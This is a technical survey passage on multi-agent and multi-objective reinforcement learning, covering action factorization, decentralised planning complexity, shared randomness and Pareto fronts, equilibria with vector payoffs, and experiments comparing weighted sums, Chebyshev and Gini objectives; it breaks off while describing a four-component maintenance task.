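A controller can avoid listing every joint action by giving each agent its own group of outputs. Ten agents with five actions each need 50 outputs, and ten agents that each choose a steering angle need ten numbers. *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) compares several such designs. In one of its tasks, four particles push boulders towards landmarks, and each particle has nine possible moves. A controller for this task needs 36 outputs if the actions are factored and 6,561 if it lists every joint action.

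Factoring loses information when the best action for one agent depends on what another does. Suppose two robots must carry a crate together, and each chooses to head for clinic A or clinic B. They score 1 if they choose the same clinic and 0 if they don't. The simplest factored estimate assigns a number to each robot's choice and adds the two numbers. In any such estimate, the values of AA and BB add up to the same total as those of AB and BA, but the true totals are 2 and 0. The least-squares fit assigns 0.5 to all four joint actions, so it doesn't favor choosing the same clinic.

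A more flexible method, monotonic mixing, lets the joint value be any function that never falls when one agent's own value rises. The controller can then find the best joint action with little computation by picking each agent's best action separately. But this method can't represent the crate task either. If the first robot's own value for A is at least as high as for B, then AB must score at least as much as BB, whereas the true scores are 0 and 1. The method can still learn to send both robots to A, but its estimates for the other joint actions will be wrong. Flavin and Sen mention aiming and firing as a practical case of such strong dependence.

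Auto-regressive designs keep the dependence between agents' actions by choosing the first agent's action, then the second's given the first, and so on, so the second robot can follow the first. This requires a sequence of calculations at every step and usually a fixed order of agents. In Flavin and Sen's comparison, auto-regressive designs had the highest overall performance but needed more computing time than designs that produce all actions at once.

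### Finding the best plan under partial observation

Computer scientists classify planning problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of their description. Bernstein and colleagues compared three versions of planning over fewer steps than there are states.

| Decision-maker | Complexity class |
|---|---|
| One controller that sees the state | P-complete |
| One controller whose observations leave the state uncertain | PSPACE-complete |
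| Two or more agents, each with its own observations | NEXP-complete |

Problems in P can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the length of the problem's description. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with polynomial memory, but the known exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and exact methods probably need doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially. With three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the state.

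The proof uses a tiling puzzle in which only certain tiles may be neighbours on a grid. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its square. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so the only way never to lose a point is for both to use the same valid tiling of the whole grid. A short description can define a grid with exponentially many squares, so even writing down the plan is a huge task. A controller that sees both squares needs only two tiles that fit each other.

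These are worst-case results, and they understate how much harder either kind of problem gets as agents are added, because complexity is measured relative to the size of a problem description that already lists every joint action. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified decentralised problems with complexities ranging from NEXP down to P. They studied, for example, agents that don't affect each other's transitions or observations, and gave polynomial-time algorithms for some tasks where the agents must reach a goal.

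Communication does not always make the decentralised problem easier. Garrido-Merchán notes that a channel that makes all observations public turns it back into the single-controller problem. Yet Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any problem class they studied. Both can hold if sending messages carries a penalty, because the agents must then also decide when a message is worth sending.

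A designer can also keep a single decision-maker without sharing all observations. Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, analyse a coordinator that has only the information all agents share. It gives each agent a rule, which the agent uses to choose actions from its private observations. In the rescue example, each rescuer has four possible rules: always left, always right, follow the signal, and do the opposite. The coordinator chooses among 16 pairs of rules, and the best pair achieves the best result possible for separate rescuers. This is an exact reduction to one controller, but the number of rules grows quickly with the number of possible private histories. An agent with two actions and ten such histories has 1,024 rules.

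### Two clinics and a shared coin

Using a weighted sum while keeping the agents separate can lose outcomes that neither simplification would lose alone. Suppose the robots with the crate now have two objectives, supplying clinic A and supplying clinic B. If both choose A, the team earns (1, 0). If both choose B, it earns (0, 1). If they choose differently, it earns nothing.

If the robots see the same coin flip, they can meet at A on heads and at B on tails, for an average of (0.5, 0.5). If each flips its own coin, they meet at each place only a quarter of the time, so the average is (0.25, 0.25).

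More generally, let the robots choose A independently with probabilities p and q. Their average outcome is (x, y) = (pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)). The square root of a product of two non-negative numbers is never more than their average, so

√x + √y ≤ (p + q)/2 + (2 − p − q)/2 = 1,

with equality only when p = q. The best outcomes under independent choice therefore lie on the curve √x + √y = 1, which bends inwards between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

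| Probability of A | Separate coins | Shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 0.25 | (0.06, 0.56) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.75 | (0.56, 0.06) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

No outcome on the curve dominates another, but maximizing a weighted sum finds only the two ends. With weight w on clinic A, the score is wpq + (1 − w)(1 − p)(1 − q). For any fixed q, this is linear in p, so either p = 0 or p = 1 maximizes it, and the same holds for q when p is fixed. The score is w if both robots choose A and 1 − w if both choose B, and every other point on the curve scores less than the larger of these. With equal weights, the ends score 0.5 and the middle scores 0.25.

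The front has a dent even though the policies are random, because the polytope theorem applies only to a single decision-maker. One controller could reach the whole straight line between the ends, and a weighted sum with equal weights would give every point on that line the same score. With separate agents but only one objective, such as supplies for A, the robots could always go to A and would not need a coin.

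### Which kinds of randomness remove the dent

Published proofs about the probabilities of different runs under a team's policies support this calculation. If the set of achievable probabilities is convex, so is the set of average returns, and the Pareto front has no dents. Khan and Subramanian studied this for teams with partial observations, as did Yüksel and Saldi (2016) in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*.

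| How the team randomises | Is the set convex? | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent randomises independently | Not in general | Khan and Subramanian; Yüksel and Saldi |
| A shared random draw selects a joint policy | Yes | Khan and Subramanian; Yüksel and Saldi, for agents whose actions don't affect what others observe |
| A coordinator randomises over the rules it gives the agents | Yes, with finitely many observations | Khan and Subramanian |
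| One controller remembers everything and randomises | Yes | Yüksel and Saldi |

The shared draw must allow different probabilities. Yüksel and Saldi include a fixed source of common randomness among the cases that need not be convex. In the clinic example, one fair coin lets the robots reach (0.5, 0.5) but not (0.75, 0.25). Two flips are enough for (0.75, 0.25), and a shared random number between 0 and 1 is enough for any split.

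Yüksel and Saldi also proved that deterministic policies are optimal when a team has a single average cost to minimise, so a shared coin can't improve the best score under any fixed weights. It does help with trade-offs and minimum requirements. If each clinic must receive at least 0.4 on average, a shared fair coin meets this requirement, but separate coins can't, because √0.4 + √0.4 is about 1.26, which is more than 1.

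Agents can share randomness without a central controller. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Amato and colleagues, 2014) describes a correlation device, a source of random signals that all agents can read. The signals don't depend on what the agents observe, so an engineer can generate them in advance and store a copy on each robot. For the clinics, the engineer could use weighted sums to train one joint policy for A and another for B. The robots could then use a stored random number to choose between the policies at the start of each run.

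The same paper shows that a correlation device can raise even a single reward if the agents lack memory. In its example, two agents can't tell two states apart, and each must choose A or B. No independent policy averages more than −R/2 per step from every starting state, where R is the size of the reward or penalty. If the agents use a shared fair coin to choose between AA and BB, they average 0. The paper also proves that agents with enough extra memory can do without the device. In the clinic task, if the robots make many trips and remember how many they have made, they can alternate between A and B and average (0.5, 0.5) without a coin.

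Conversely, a single controller doesn't always randomise jointly. Many factored controllers compute probabilities for each agent's actions and draw the actions independently. In a single trip to the clinics, such a controller can reach only the curve, like the separate robots. An auto-regressive controller can reach the straight line, because it can choose a clinic at random for the first robot and then send the second to the same place.

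### Agents with different goals

The upper-bound argument no longer applies when agents have their own rewards. Suppose two firms, X and Y, each send a robot to the same loading bay, where a robot can wait its turn or push in. The first number in each cell is X's reward and the second is Y's.

| | Y waits | Y pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| X waits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| X pushes in | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A controller that maximises the sum makes both robots wait, for a total of 6. If each firm controls its own robot, however, X does better by pushing in whatever Y does, and so does Y. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to push in, for a total of 2. The controller's plan is better for both firms, but it lasts only if the controller, a contract or a penalty prevents them from leaving it. (Selfish drivers on a road network can create a similar gap.)

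Maximising the sum can also lead to a plan that one firm would never accept. If pushing in past a waiting robot is worth 7 instead of 5, the total is largest when one robot pushes in and the other gets nothing.

A designer can restrict the controller to recommendations that no agent gains by ignoring. The result is called a correlated equilibrium. A traffic light is a familiar example, because each driver can infer from their own signal whether the others will stop or go. Garrido-Merchán notes that linear programming can find such an equilibrium efficiently when the game's payoffs are listed in full. This restriction doesn't help at the loading bay, where a firm gains by ignoring any recommendation to wait.

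In a potential game, a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Maximising this function gives an equilibrium, but the function need not be the sum of the rewards. In the loading bay example, it would have to rise by 2 when one robot switches from waiting to pushing in while another waits, although the sum falls by 1. Garrido-Merchán lists no sound reduction to a single agent for games with individual rewards and no special structure.

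### When a vector game becomes an ordinary one

When each agent also has several objectives, its rewards can be combined into a weighted sum, as MOMAland's LineariseReward wrapper does. If the agents' utilities are linear and their weights are known, this gives an ordinary game with the same equilibria under either way of averaging. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this conversion to adapt an existing learning algorithm to games with vector rewards.

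In single-step games where agents maximise average utility, the same conversion works even when utility is non-linear. As *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) explains, applying each agent's known utility function to every entry in the payoff table produces an ordinary game. Every ordinary game with finitely many agents and actions has a Nash equilibrium if the agents may randomise.

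When each agent's utility is a non-linear function of its average reward vector, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose two friends often take two-day trips together, and each chooses beach or museum for one of the days. Both receive the same reward vector, which counts beach days and museum days and averages (x, y) over many trips. The first friend likes to specialise and has utility x² + y². The second likes variety and has utility xy.

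| Choices | Days (x, y) | First friend's utility | Second friend's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both beach | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| One beach, one museum | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Both museum | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |

If the friends apply their utilities to each trip and then average the results, the first wants to match and the second wants to differ. In equilibrium, each flips a fair coin. The first friend's average utility is then 3 for either choice, so that friend gains nothing by changing the odds.

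If they average the days first, the coin flips give (1, 1) and the first friend's utility is 2. The first friend can raise this to 2.5 by always choosing the beach while the second friend keeps flipping, which moves the average to (1.5, 0.5). The second friend can then restore the balance by always choosing the museum. In general, let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second friends choose the beach. The second friend can always bring the average back to (1, 1), which they prefer to any other average, by setting q = 1 − p. But at (1, 1) the first friend can always gain by choosing one activity every time. So at least one friend has a reason to change at every combination of p and q.

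The usual proof that an equilibrium exists fails here because a random mixture of beach and museum can be worse for the first friend than either choice alone. In an ordinary game, an agent that gets the same utility from two actions also gets it from any random mixture of them. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* concludes that scalarising the payoffs in advance is generally inappropriate for this criterion, and that the two criteria may have no equilibria in common.

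### Pareto-Nash equilibria

A Pareto-Nash equilibrium doesn't depend on the agents' weights, because it requires only that each agent is on its own front given the others' policies. Lin and colleagues proved that finite games with a fixed number of steps always have such an equilibrium. They also proved that the Pareto-Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the weighted games in which every objective has a positive weight. The proof has two directions:

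1. Start from a Nash equilibrium of a weighted game. Each agent maximises a sum with positive weights, so none of its other policies can dominate its current one.
2. Start from a Pareto-Nash equilibrium and hold all agents but one fixed. The remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, where the polytope theorem provides positive weights that make its current policy optimal. Repeating this for each agent gives the weights for the whole game.

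If a weight can be zero, a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game can include a dominated action. Suppose an agent has two actions, with payoffs (0, 0) and (1, 0). With all the weight on the second objective, the actions tie, so the agent may choose (0, 0) in equilibrium although (1, 0) dominates it. If zero weights are allowed, the weighted games give the weak Pareto-Nash equilibria, in which no agent can improve all its objectives at once.

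The theorem is consistent with the clinic example, where maximising a weighted sum misses almost the whole curve, because the theorem concerns equilibria, not maxima. With equal weights, if one robot flips a fair coin, the other scores 0.25 whichever clinic it chooses. Two separate fair coins are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game, and (0.25, 0.25) is a Pareto-Nash outcome. But both robots could score 0.5 by choosing the same clinic, so an algorithm that maximises the team's weighted sum would reject the coin flips. Every other point on the curve between its ends is also an equilibrium for some weights that such an algorithm would reject. If both robots choose A with probability p, those weights are 1 − p for A and p for B.

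These equilibria are also fragile. If one robot starts to favour A slightly, the other does best by always choosing A. This supports Wang and colleagues' objection that the Pareto-Nash condition is too weak for cooperative tasks. It allows outcomes that the team could easily improve by changing two policies together.

Lin and colleagues also designed an algorithm for cases where the weights become known only after data collection. The agents first explore without any weights, and the algorithm then computes an equilibrium for each requested set of weights. With enough data, every equilibrium it computes is likely to be close to a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium of the true game. The algorithm is assumed to have an exact method for finding Nash equilibria, a problem that is hard in general, so the guarantee limits the amount of data needed but not the computing time.

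### Why agents may hide their preferences

All these conversions need each agent's weights or utility function. According to *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (2020), many researchers accept that an agent may not want to reveal its utility in full and that utility can be non-linear, but most theoretical work assumes it is linear.

An agent can have a good reason to conceal or misstate its weights. Suppose the two robots with the crate belong to different owners, and a controller picks the clinic with the higher total of the owners' stated weights.

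| Statements | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest: (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) | 0.9 | 1.1 | B |
| First owner exaggerates: (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.7) | 1.3 | 0.7 | A |
| Both exaggerate: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |

By exaggerating, the first owner raises the true value of the result from 0.4 to 0.6. The second owner then has the same incentive. If both exaggerate, the result is a tie, and the weights no longer reflect how strongly either owner cares. Neither a better learning algorithm nor more computing power would solve this, because the controller is maximising a reward with the wrong weights.

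Separate agents face a related difficulty because they typically don't know each other's utility functions. *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (2021) tested four ways for one agent to tell another which actions it prefers, in two-player games where each agent maximizes the utility of its average payoffs. A fifth method let agents learn when to communicate, and they learned to do so in both self-interested and cooperative settings. In some cases, communication led to policies that kept cycling instead of settling on a fixed choice.

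## Experiments on weighted sums in simulated tasks

In theory, a weighted sum misses any outcome in a concave part of the Pareto front when policies are deterministic. Deep Sea Treasure is a standard task for testing this, and Mossalam and colleagues' submarine task was a version of it. The submarine loses 1 point per step, and the larger treasures are farther away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ten treasures on the usual map have the following values.

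| Treasure | Steps away | Discounted treasure | Discounted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.62 | −2.71 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.97 | −4.10 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.66 | −5.22 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.83 | −5.70 |
| 16 | 9 | 6.89 | −6.13 |
| 24 | 13 | 6.78 | −7.46 |
| 50 | 14 | 12.71 | −7.71 |
| 74 | 17 | 13.71 | −8.33 |
| 124 | 19 | 18.61 | −8.65 |

Shah and Jeewa, in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared three tabular algorithms on this map. Tabular algorithms store separate estimates for every state and action instead of training a neural network. Two of the three are forms of Q-learning that estimate the return on each objective and then pick the action with the best weighted sum or the best Chebyshev score. Both ran once for each of eleven evenly spaced weights. The third, Pareto Q-learning, needs no weights. All results are averages over ten random seeds.

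### How Pareto Q-learning works

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each action in each state, its estimate of the return. Pareto Q-learning stores a set of vectors, one for each undominated outcome that it knows how to reach. It updates an action's set in three steps:

1. Collect the outcomes known to be reachable from the next state and discard the dominated ones.
2. Multiply the remaining vectors by the discount factor.
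3. Add the action's immediate reward to each of them.

Suppose a step earns (0, −1) and leads to a cell from which the submarine can reach (5, −3) or (9, −6). The set for that step is then (4.5, −3.7) and (8.1, −6.4). A single training run builds the whole front this way. The user then picks an outcome, and the submarine uses the sets to choose actions that lead to it. Memory use is a drawback because every state and action needs its own set, and the sets can grow.

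### Two treasures out of nine

The true front has a hypervolume of 801.84, measured from the reference point (0, −50). The last column of the next table shows the shares recalculated from (0, −10), assuming every run kept the farthest treasure.

| Method | Solutions kept | Hypervolume | Share of true value | Share from (0, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 | 97% | 58% |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 97% | 61% |
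| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 100% | 100% |

The weighted sum kept only the nearest and the farthest treasure, yet it lost just 3% of the hypervolume. The loss is this small because the reference point sets time at −50, although with a discount factor of 0.9 the time penalties can never total more than 10. Any set with the farthest treasure therefore gains the empty strip between −50 and −10, which accounts for 744 of the 801.84 hypervolume. Moving the reference point to −10 removes the strip and makes the loss obvious.

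The treasure worth 24 is not on the discounted front, although Shah and Jeewa count it among the ten solutions on the true front and report that Pareto Q-learning missed it. The table of treasures shows that the treasure worth 16 is better on both objectives, with a discounted value of 6.89 instead of 6.78 and a penalty of 6.13 instead of 7.46. The other nine treasures alone have a hypervolume of 801.84, so Pareto Q-learning found the whole front.

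The weighted sum also did as well as it could. No weights select any treasure other than the nearest and the farthest, because the rest lie below the straight line between those two. The nearest is best when treasure has a weight of 0.3 or less, and the farthest is best when the weight is 0.4 or more. Eleven training runs could therefore produce only two results, and optimistic linear support would have established this in three runs.

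How much this matters depends on the user. A submarine that goes to the farthest treasure on two trips out of three and to the nearest on the third averages (12.74, −6.10). This beats the treasure worth 50 on both objectives, and similar mixtures beat every other treasure in between. The two policies are therefore enough for a user who cares about averages and accepts such mixtures. But with the weighted sum, a user who must finish every trip within ten steps can get only the treasure worth 1, although the best treasure within that limit is worth 16.

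### Why Chebyshev scalarisation did little better

In theory, Chebyshev scalarisation can reach all nine treasures. With only eleven weights, and an ideal point four units above the best value on each objective, an exact search over whole trips would return the five treasures worth 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. The learner kept three. The third was usually the treasure worth 3 and sometimes the one worth 2 or 74, none of which is the best choice for any of the eleven weights.

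So the fault lies in the learning procedure rather than the formula. At each cell, the algorithm applies the Chebyshev formula to the returns it expects from that cell onwards and ignores the steps already taken, so the action that scores best may not belong to the best whole trip. This problem arises because the Chebyshev scores for the parts of a trip don't sum to the score for the whole trip. A weighted sum avoids it.

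Shah and Jeewa also observed that both scalarised learners found some solutions during training and later lost them. They see this as a weakness of scalarisation and suggest that the formulas favour certain regions of the front. For the weighted sum, a simpler explanation is that a learner with a high weight on treasure may find the treasure worth 16 before the one worth 124, and then correctly switch to the latter. The experiment recorded only the current policy for each weight. An outer loop that archives every undominated policy, as MOMAland's does, could have kept the earlier solutions with almost no overhead, though it would not be guaranteed to find them.

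The difference in training time is harder to explain away. Pareto Q-learning settled after about 60,000 steps. The scalarised learners needed about 150,000 steps per weight, or 1.65 million for all eleven.

### Four-Room

The two formulas rank in the opposite order on the second task, Four-Room. An agent walks through a maze and collects three kinds of shapes, and each kind is a separate objective. Nobody knows the true front. Shah and Jeewa used 64 weight vectors and trained for 800,000 steps with each, this time with a discount factor of 0.99.

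The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38, against 49 for Chebyshev scalarisation. It also found more solutions, although the paper gives the numbers as 14 and 11 in the text and as 12 and 9 in a table. The weighted sum was still finding new solutions after 600,000 steps, while Chebyshev scalarisation had stopped by 400,000. Most of the weighted sum's solutions collected many red circles, whereas Chebyshev scalarisation mainly balanced green triangles against blue squares.

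A formula that can in principle reach more of the front may thus cover less of it after training. How much of the front both formulas missed is unknown, because Pareto Q-learning, the method that did best on the small task, could not handle the number of states and actions in this maze. The paper's general recommendation to move from outer loops to algorithms that learn all solutions at once therefore rests on Deep Sea Treasure alone.

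### What discounting does to a small test

A tabular test is easy to check because it has no neural network whose errors could hide the effect of the formula, and a reader can list every outcome by hand. But that list depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, the treasure worth 24 has a discounted value of 21.3 and the one worth 16 only 14.8, so both are on the front.

At 0.8, the effect is stronger. Shah and Jeewa dropped this value because their learners performed poorly and failed to find optimal solutions. But at this value the farthest treasure is worth only 2.23, while the one nine steps away is worth 2.68 and takes less time. An optimal learner would skip the farthest treasure, so their learners may have been behaving correctly.

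The shape of the front in Deep Sea Treasure was also a design choice. The task shows that a weighted sum can miss seven of nine deterministic solutions, but not how often the fronts of practical tasks have concave regions this deep.

### Measured costs of fairness

When the objectives are the results of different users, a poor trade-off means that somebody gets very little. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer compared training on an equally weighted sum with training on the generalised Gini function. They changed ordinary policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy directly, as follows:

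1. Estimate the return of each user under the current policy.
2. Rank the users from worst to best.
3. Give the worst-off user the largest weight, the next one half of that, and so on.
4. Update the policy to increase this weighted sum, then start again.

Each update therefore uses a weighted sum, but the weights shift towards whoever has the lowest returns. The deep Q-learning version applies the Gini function to the predicted returns when it compares actions. This is simpler, but it optimises average welfare, which is a lower bound on the intended goal, and it produces only deterministic policies.

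The 2020 experiments covered two endangered species sharing a habitat, four roads meeting at one set of traffic lights, and sixteen computers sharing a network. Gini training gave higher welfare scores than training on the sum in all three. In the species task, training on the sum produced a higher total population but left the two species much more unequal. At the traffic lights, Gini training raised the average waiting time, though Siddique, Weng and Zimmer consider the increase limited. They present these results mainly as graphs.

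Siddique, Li and colleagues give exact totals for two newer tasks. One is a version of the four-room maze with three kinds of resource. The other, Harvest-Regrow, has four crops that differ in value and in how fast they grow back. The "users" are the resources and crops, so the worst-off user is the kind that the agent collects least. The researchers trained PPO, deep Q-learning (DQN) and A2C on the sum and on the Gini function. A2C is related to PPO but does not limit the size of each policy change.

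| Task and algorithm | Sum: total | Sum: worst-off | Gini: total | Gini: worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, PPO | 290.0 | 0.03 | 280.1 | 57.05 |
| Four rooms, A2C | 281.2 | 0.18 | 257.2 | 2.79 |
| Four rooms, DQN | 286.4 | 0.31 | 285.8 | 0.24 |
| Harvest-Regrow, PPO | 700.3 | 0.01 | 483.1 | 52.12 |
| Harvest-Regrow, A2C | 599.8 | 0.01 | 613.5 | 0.00 |
| Harvest-Regrow, DQN | 529.9 | 0.09 | 618.9 | 0.05 |

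Every algorithm trained on the sum left the worst-off with almost nothing. With PPO, Gini training fixed this in both tasks, but it reduced the total by very different amounts. In the four rooms the total fell by 3%, or about 0.2 units for each unit the worst-off gained. In Harvest-Regrow it fell by 31%, or more than 4 units for each unit gained. The crops resemble the two jobs that compete for one machine, because time spent on a less productive crop is taken from a more productive one. A designer can't predict how much fairness will reduce the total in one task from how much it did in another.

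The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the choice of goal, because a fair goal helps little if the algorithm doesn't come close to maximising it. Gini training with A2C raised the return of the worst-off only slightly in the four rooms and not at all in Harvest-Regrow. With DQN, it didn't help in either task.

### Was the sum itself well trained?

In the table's Harvest-Regrow results, A2C and DQN achieved higher totals when they trained on the Gini function than when they trained on the total itself. Both algorithms therefore failed to maximize the total when they trained on it.

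A third method in the same experiment confirms this. Siddique, Li and colleagues take a policy trained on the sum, leave it unchanged, and adjust its choices while it runs. A separate network estimates how much each action would add to Gini welfare, given what each user has received so far. If π(a) is the original probability of action a and Q(a) is this estimate, the adjusted probability is proportional to

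π(a) × exp(λQ(a)),

where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. In Harvest-Regrow, this raised PPO's total from 700 to 804. The true cost of Gini training with PPO is therefore at least 40% of the achievable total, not 31%.

The adjustment reduced inequality between the crops, but it barely helped the worst-off crop, whose return rose from 0.01 to 0.03. This may be because the formula multiplies the original probabilities, so an action that the original policy almost never takes remains rare unless its estimated benefit is very large. The method worked better in the species task, where it gave the weaker species the highest population of all the methods tested. It works poorly when the original policy neglects someone, so it is better suited to policies that already serve everyone to some extent.

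Both studies used equal weights, so these comparisons don't test weighted sums in general. An engineer who saw that PPO ignored three of the four crops would probably raise the weights on those three and train again, but the table includes no such run.

### Fairness across many weights

Siddique, Li and Cao varied the weights. They started with Envelope, an algorithm that trains one network on weighted sums for all weight vectors. They first replaced the weighted sum with the Gini function, then added each user's running total to the state, and finally let the policy randomise. They tested each version on the two-species task, a grid with three kinds of resource, and an online shop that chooses which of seven products to advertise. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a column.

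| Version | Species | Resources | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope (weighted sum) | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Gini function | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| Gini function and running totals | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| Gini function, running totals and randomness | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Changing the formula alone lowered the hypervolume slightly in all three tasks, by less than the variation between runs. The gains came with the running totals and the randomness. Both could help a weighted-sum learner too, at least when training is imperfect, but the experiment did not include a version of Envelope with them.

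The Gini versions had higher welfare scores than Envelope in all three tasks. However, Siddique, Li and Cao calculated fairness over all the policies in each algorithm's set. Envelope's set is supposed to contain lopsided policies, since some users ask for them. A user who wants a fair outcome needs only one fair policy, and an average over the whole set doesn't show whether it contains one.

The same difficulty affects their test with new weights. With weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) on the two species, Envelope produced unequal populations and the Gini versions produced more balanced ones. But a user who chooses the first or last pair may want an unequal result. The Gini function applies weights by rank rather than by species, so those two pairs are identical after sorting. This protects the weaker species but prevents the user from favouring a particular one. Only the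 equal weights test balance fairly, and Envelope did worse with them.

### When a sum treats everyone alike

A plain sum did much better where all users were interchangeable. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) studied a company that maintains identical machines and can replace only a limited number at a time. Each machine serves different customers, so frequent breakdowns of one machine would be unfair to its customers. As with interchangeable taxi drivers, a policy that maximises the sum and treats all machines alike also maximises Gini welfare.

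The researchers built this symmetry into a network. The network receives the proportion of machines in each condition rather than a list of each machine's condition. It then distributes replacements among the conditions, so it cannot favour a particular machine. They compared it with an ordinary network that was also trained on the sum but received each machine's condition separately.

The next table gives the Gini welfare for five machines under two sets of costs. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, so no score can exceed 20.

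| Method | First set of costs | Second set of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Sum, symmetric network | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Sum, symmetric network trained on two to five machines | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Sum, ordinary network | 12.83 | 14.73 |
| Replace each machine in turn | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Random | 8.95 | 11.98 |

With the second set of costs, the symmetric network came within 0.3% of the fairest possible policy, even though its reward contained no term for fairness. The ordinary network lost about 7% on the same reward. With the first set, the symmetric network clearly led only after training on several fleet sizes.

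Replacing the machines strictly in turn gives each an equal share of replacements, but it produced lower welfare than any of the methods trained on the sum. It replaces machines that still work well while others remain in poor condition. The difference was larger for two machines, with welfare of 10.05 against 14.12 for the first set of costs.

Tu and colleagues also trained the symmetric design on 10 machines and then used it for 20 to 100 without further training. Its scores were similar to those of networks trained for each size. An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as machines are added, because the number of joint conditions grows exponentially.

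These scores apply the Gini function to average returns over 1,000 simulated runs, so one machine can still be unlucky in any single run.

### Plain sums in multi-task learning

Multi-task learning trains one network to do several tasks, such as recognising different features of a photograph. Each task has a loss that measures the network's errors, and the simplest approach is to minimise the sum of the losses. Many researchers argued that this works badly because the tasks interfere with each other, and they designed special optimisers to prevent the interference.

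For example, suppose task A improves fastest when two parameters change in the direction (2, 0), and task B when they change in the direction (−1, 1). The sum of these directions, (1, 1), helps A but, to a first approximation, does nothing for B. One kind of optimiser removes from each direction the part that opposes the other task. This leaves (1, 1) for A and (0, 1) for B, and their sum, (1, 2), helps both.

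Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested whether such corrections improve on the plain sum. With the usual regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task learning, the plain sum matched or outperformed the complex optimisers in both supervised learning (where a network learns from examples with known answers) and reinforcement learning. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training data, for instance by penalising large parameters.

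Kurin and colleagues suggest that many special optimisers work partly by regularising. If so, their advantage would shrink once the plain sum is regularised too. The special optimisers also take more computation, because most need a separate gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) for every task. With ten tasks, that is ten gradients per update, whereas the plain sum needs one.

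This is good evidence against the common explanation that weighted sums do poorly because adding objectives makes training fail. It is also a reason to be suspicious when a new method beats a sum that nobody tuned with the same care. In Harvest-Regrow, for example, all three learners trained on the sum fell short of totals that other methods reached.

Multi-task experiments are weaker evidence about trade-offs. A sufficiently large network can often do each of its tasks about as well as a specialist, because being good at one doesn't rule out being good at another. The tasks conflict mostly during training. A submarine, by contrast, cannot reach the nearest and the farthest treasure on the same trip, however large its network. Multi-task experiments usually look for one network that performs well on everything, so a weighted sum succeeds if it finds that network. They don't test whether different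 weights would produce the full range of compromises.

Results from supervised learning should be applied to reinforcement learning with particular caution, because in supervised learning the training data do not depend on the weights. A network that learns to recognise both faces and cars sees examples of both throughout training, even if the loss for cars has a small weight. A reinforcement learner collects its own data. Once it has learned to harvest only the most rewarding crop, it rarely visits the others and has little chance to discover that they were worth harvesting too. Kurin and colleagues' reinforcement learning results show that a plain sum can still work. But in multi-task reinforcement learning the designer usually decides which task the agent practises next, so no task disappears from the data. When all the objectives belong to one task, the agent's behaviour determines how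 much it learns about each.

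## Experiments comparing one controller with several agents

When all agents share one reward, an ideal controller that sees everything does at least as well as separate agents, but a learning algorithm may not find that controller. Most experiments can only rank algorithms against each other, because nobody knows the best possible result. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) chose tasks small enough for a planning program to solve almost exactly, so they could measure how far each algorithm fell short of the near-optimal solution.

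### Four components and a near-optimal plan

The task is to maintain a system of four components, such as the pumps in a waterworks. Each component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At each step the maintenance team can leave each component alone, inspect it or repair it, which makes 3⁴ = 81 joint actions. An undamaged component has an 18–28% chance per step of becoming badly damaged, and a badly damaged one has a 13–22% chance of failing. Repairs cost 30 to 90. Inspections cost 3 to 8 and sometimes give the wrong answer. Starting work adds a fixed fee of 4, so agents save by intervening at the same time. Each step also adds a cost of 750 times the probability that the system has failed.

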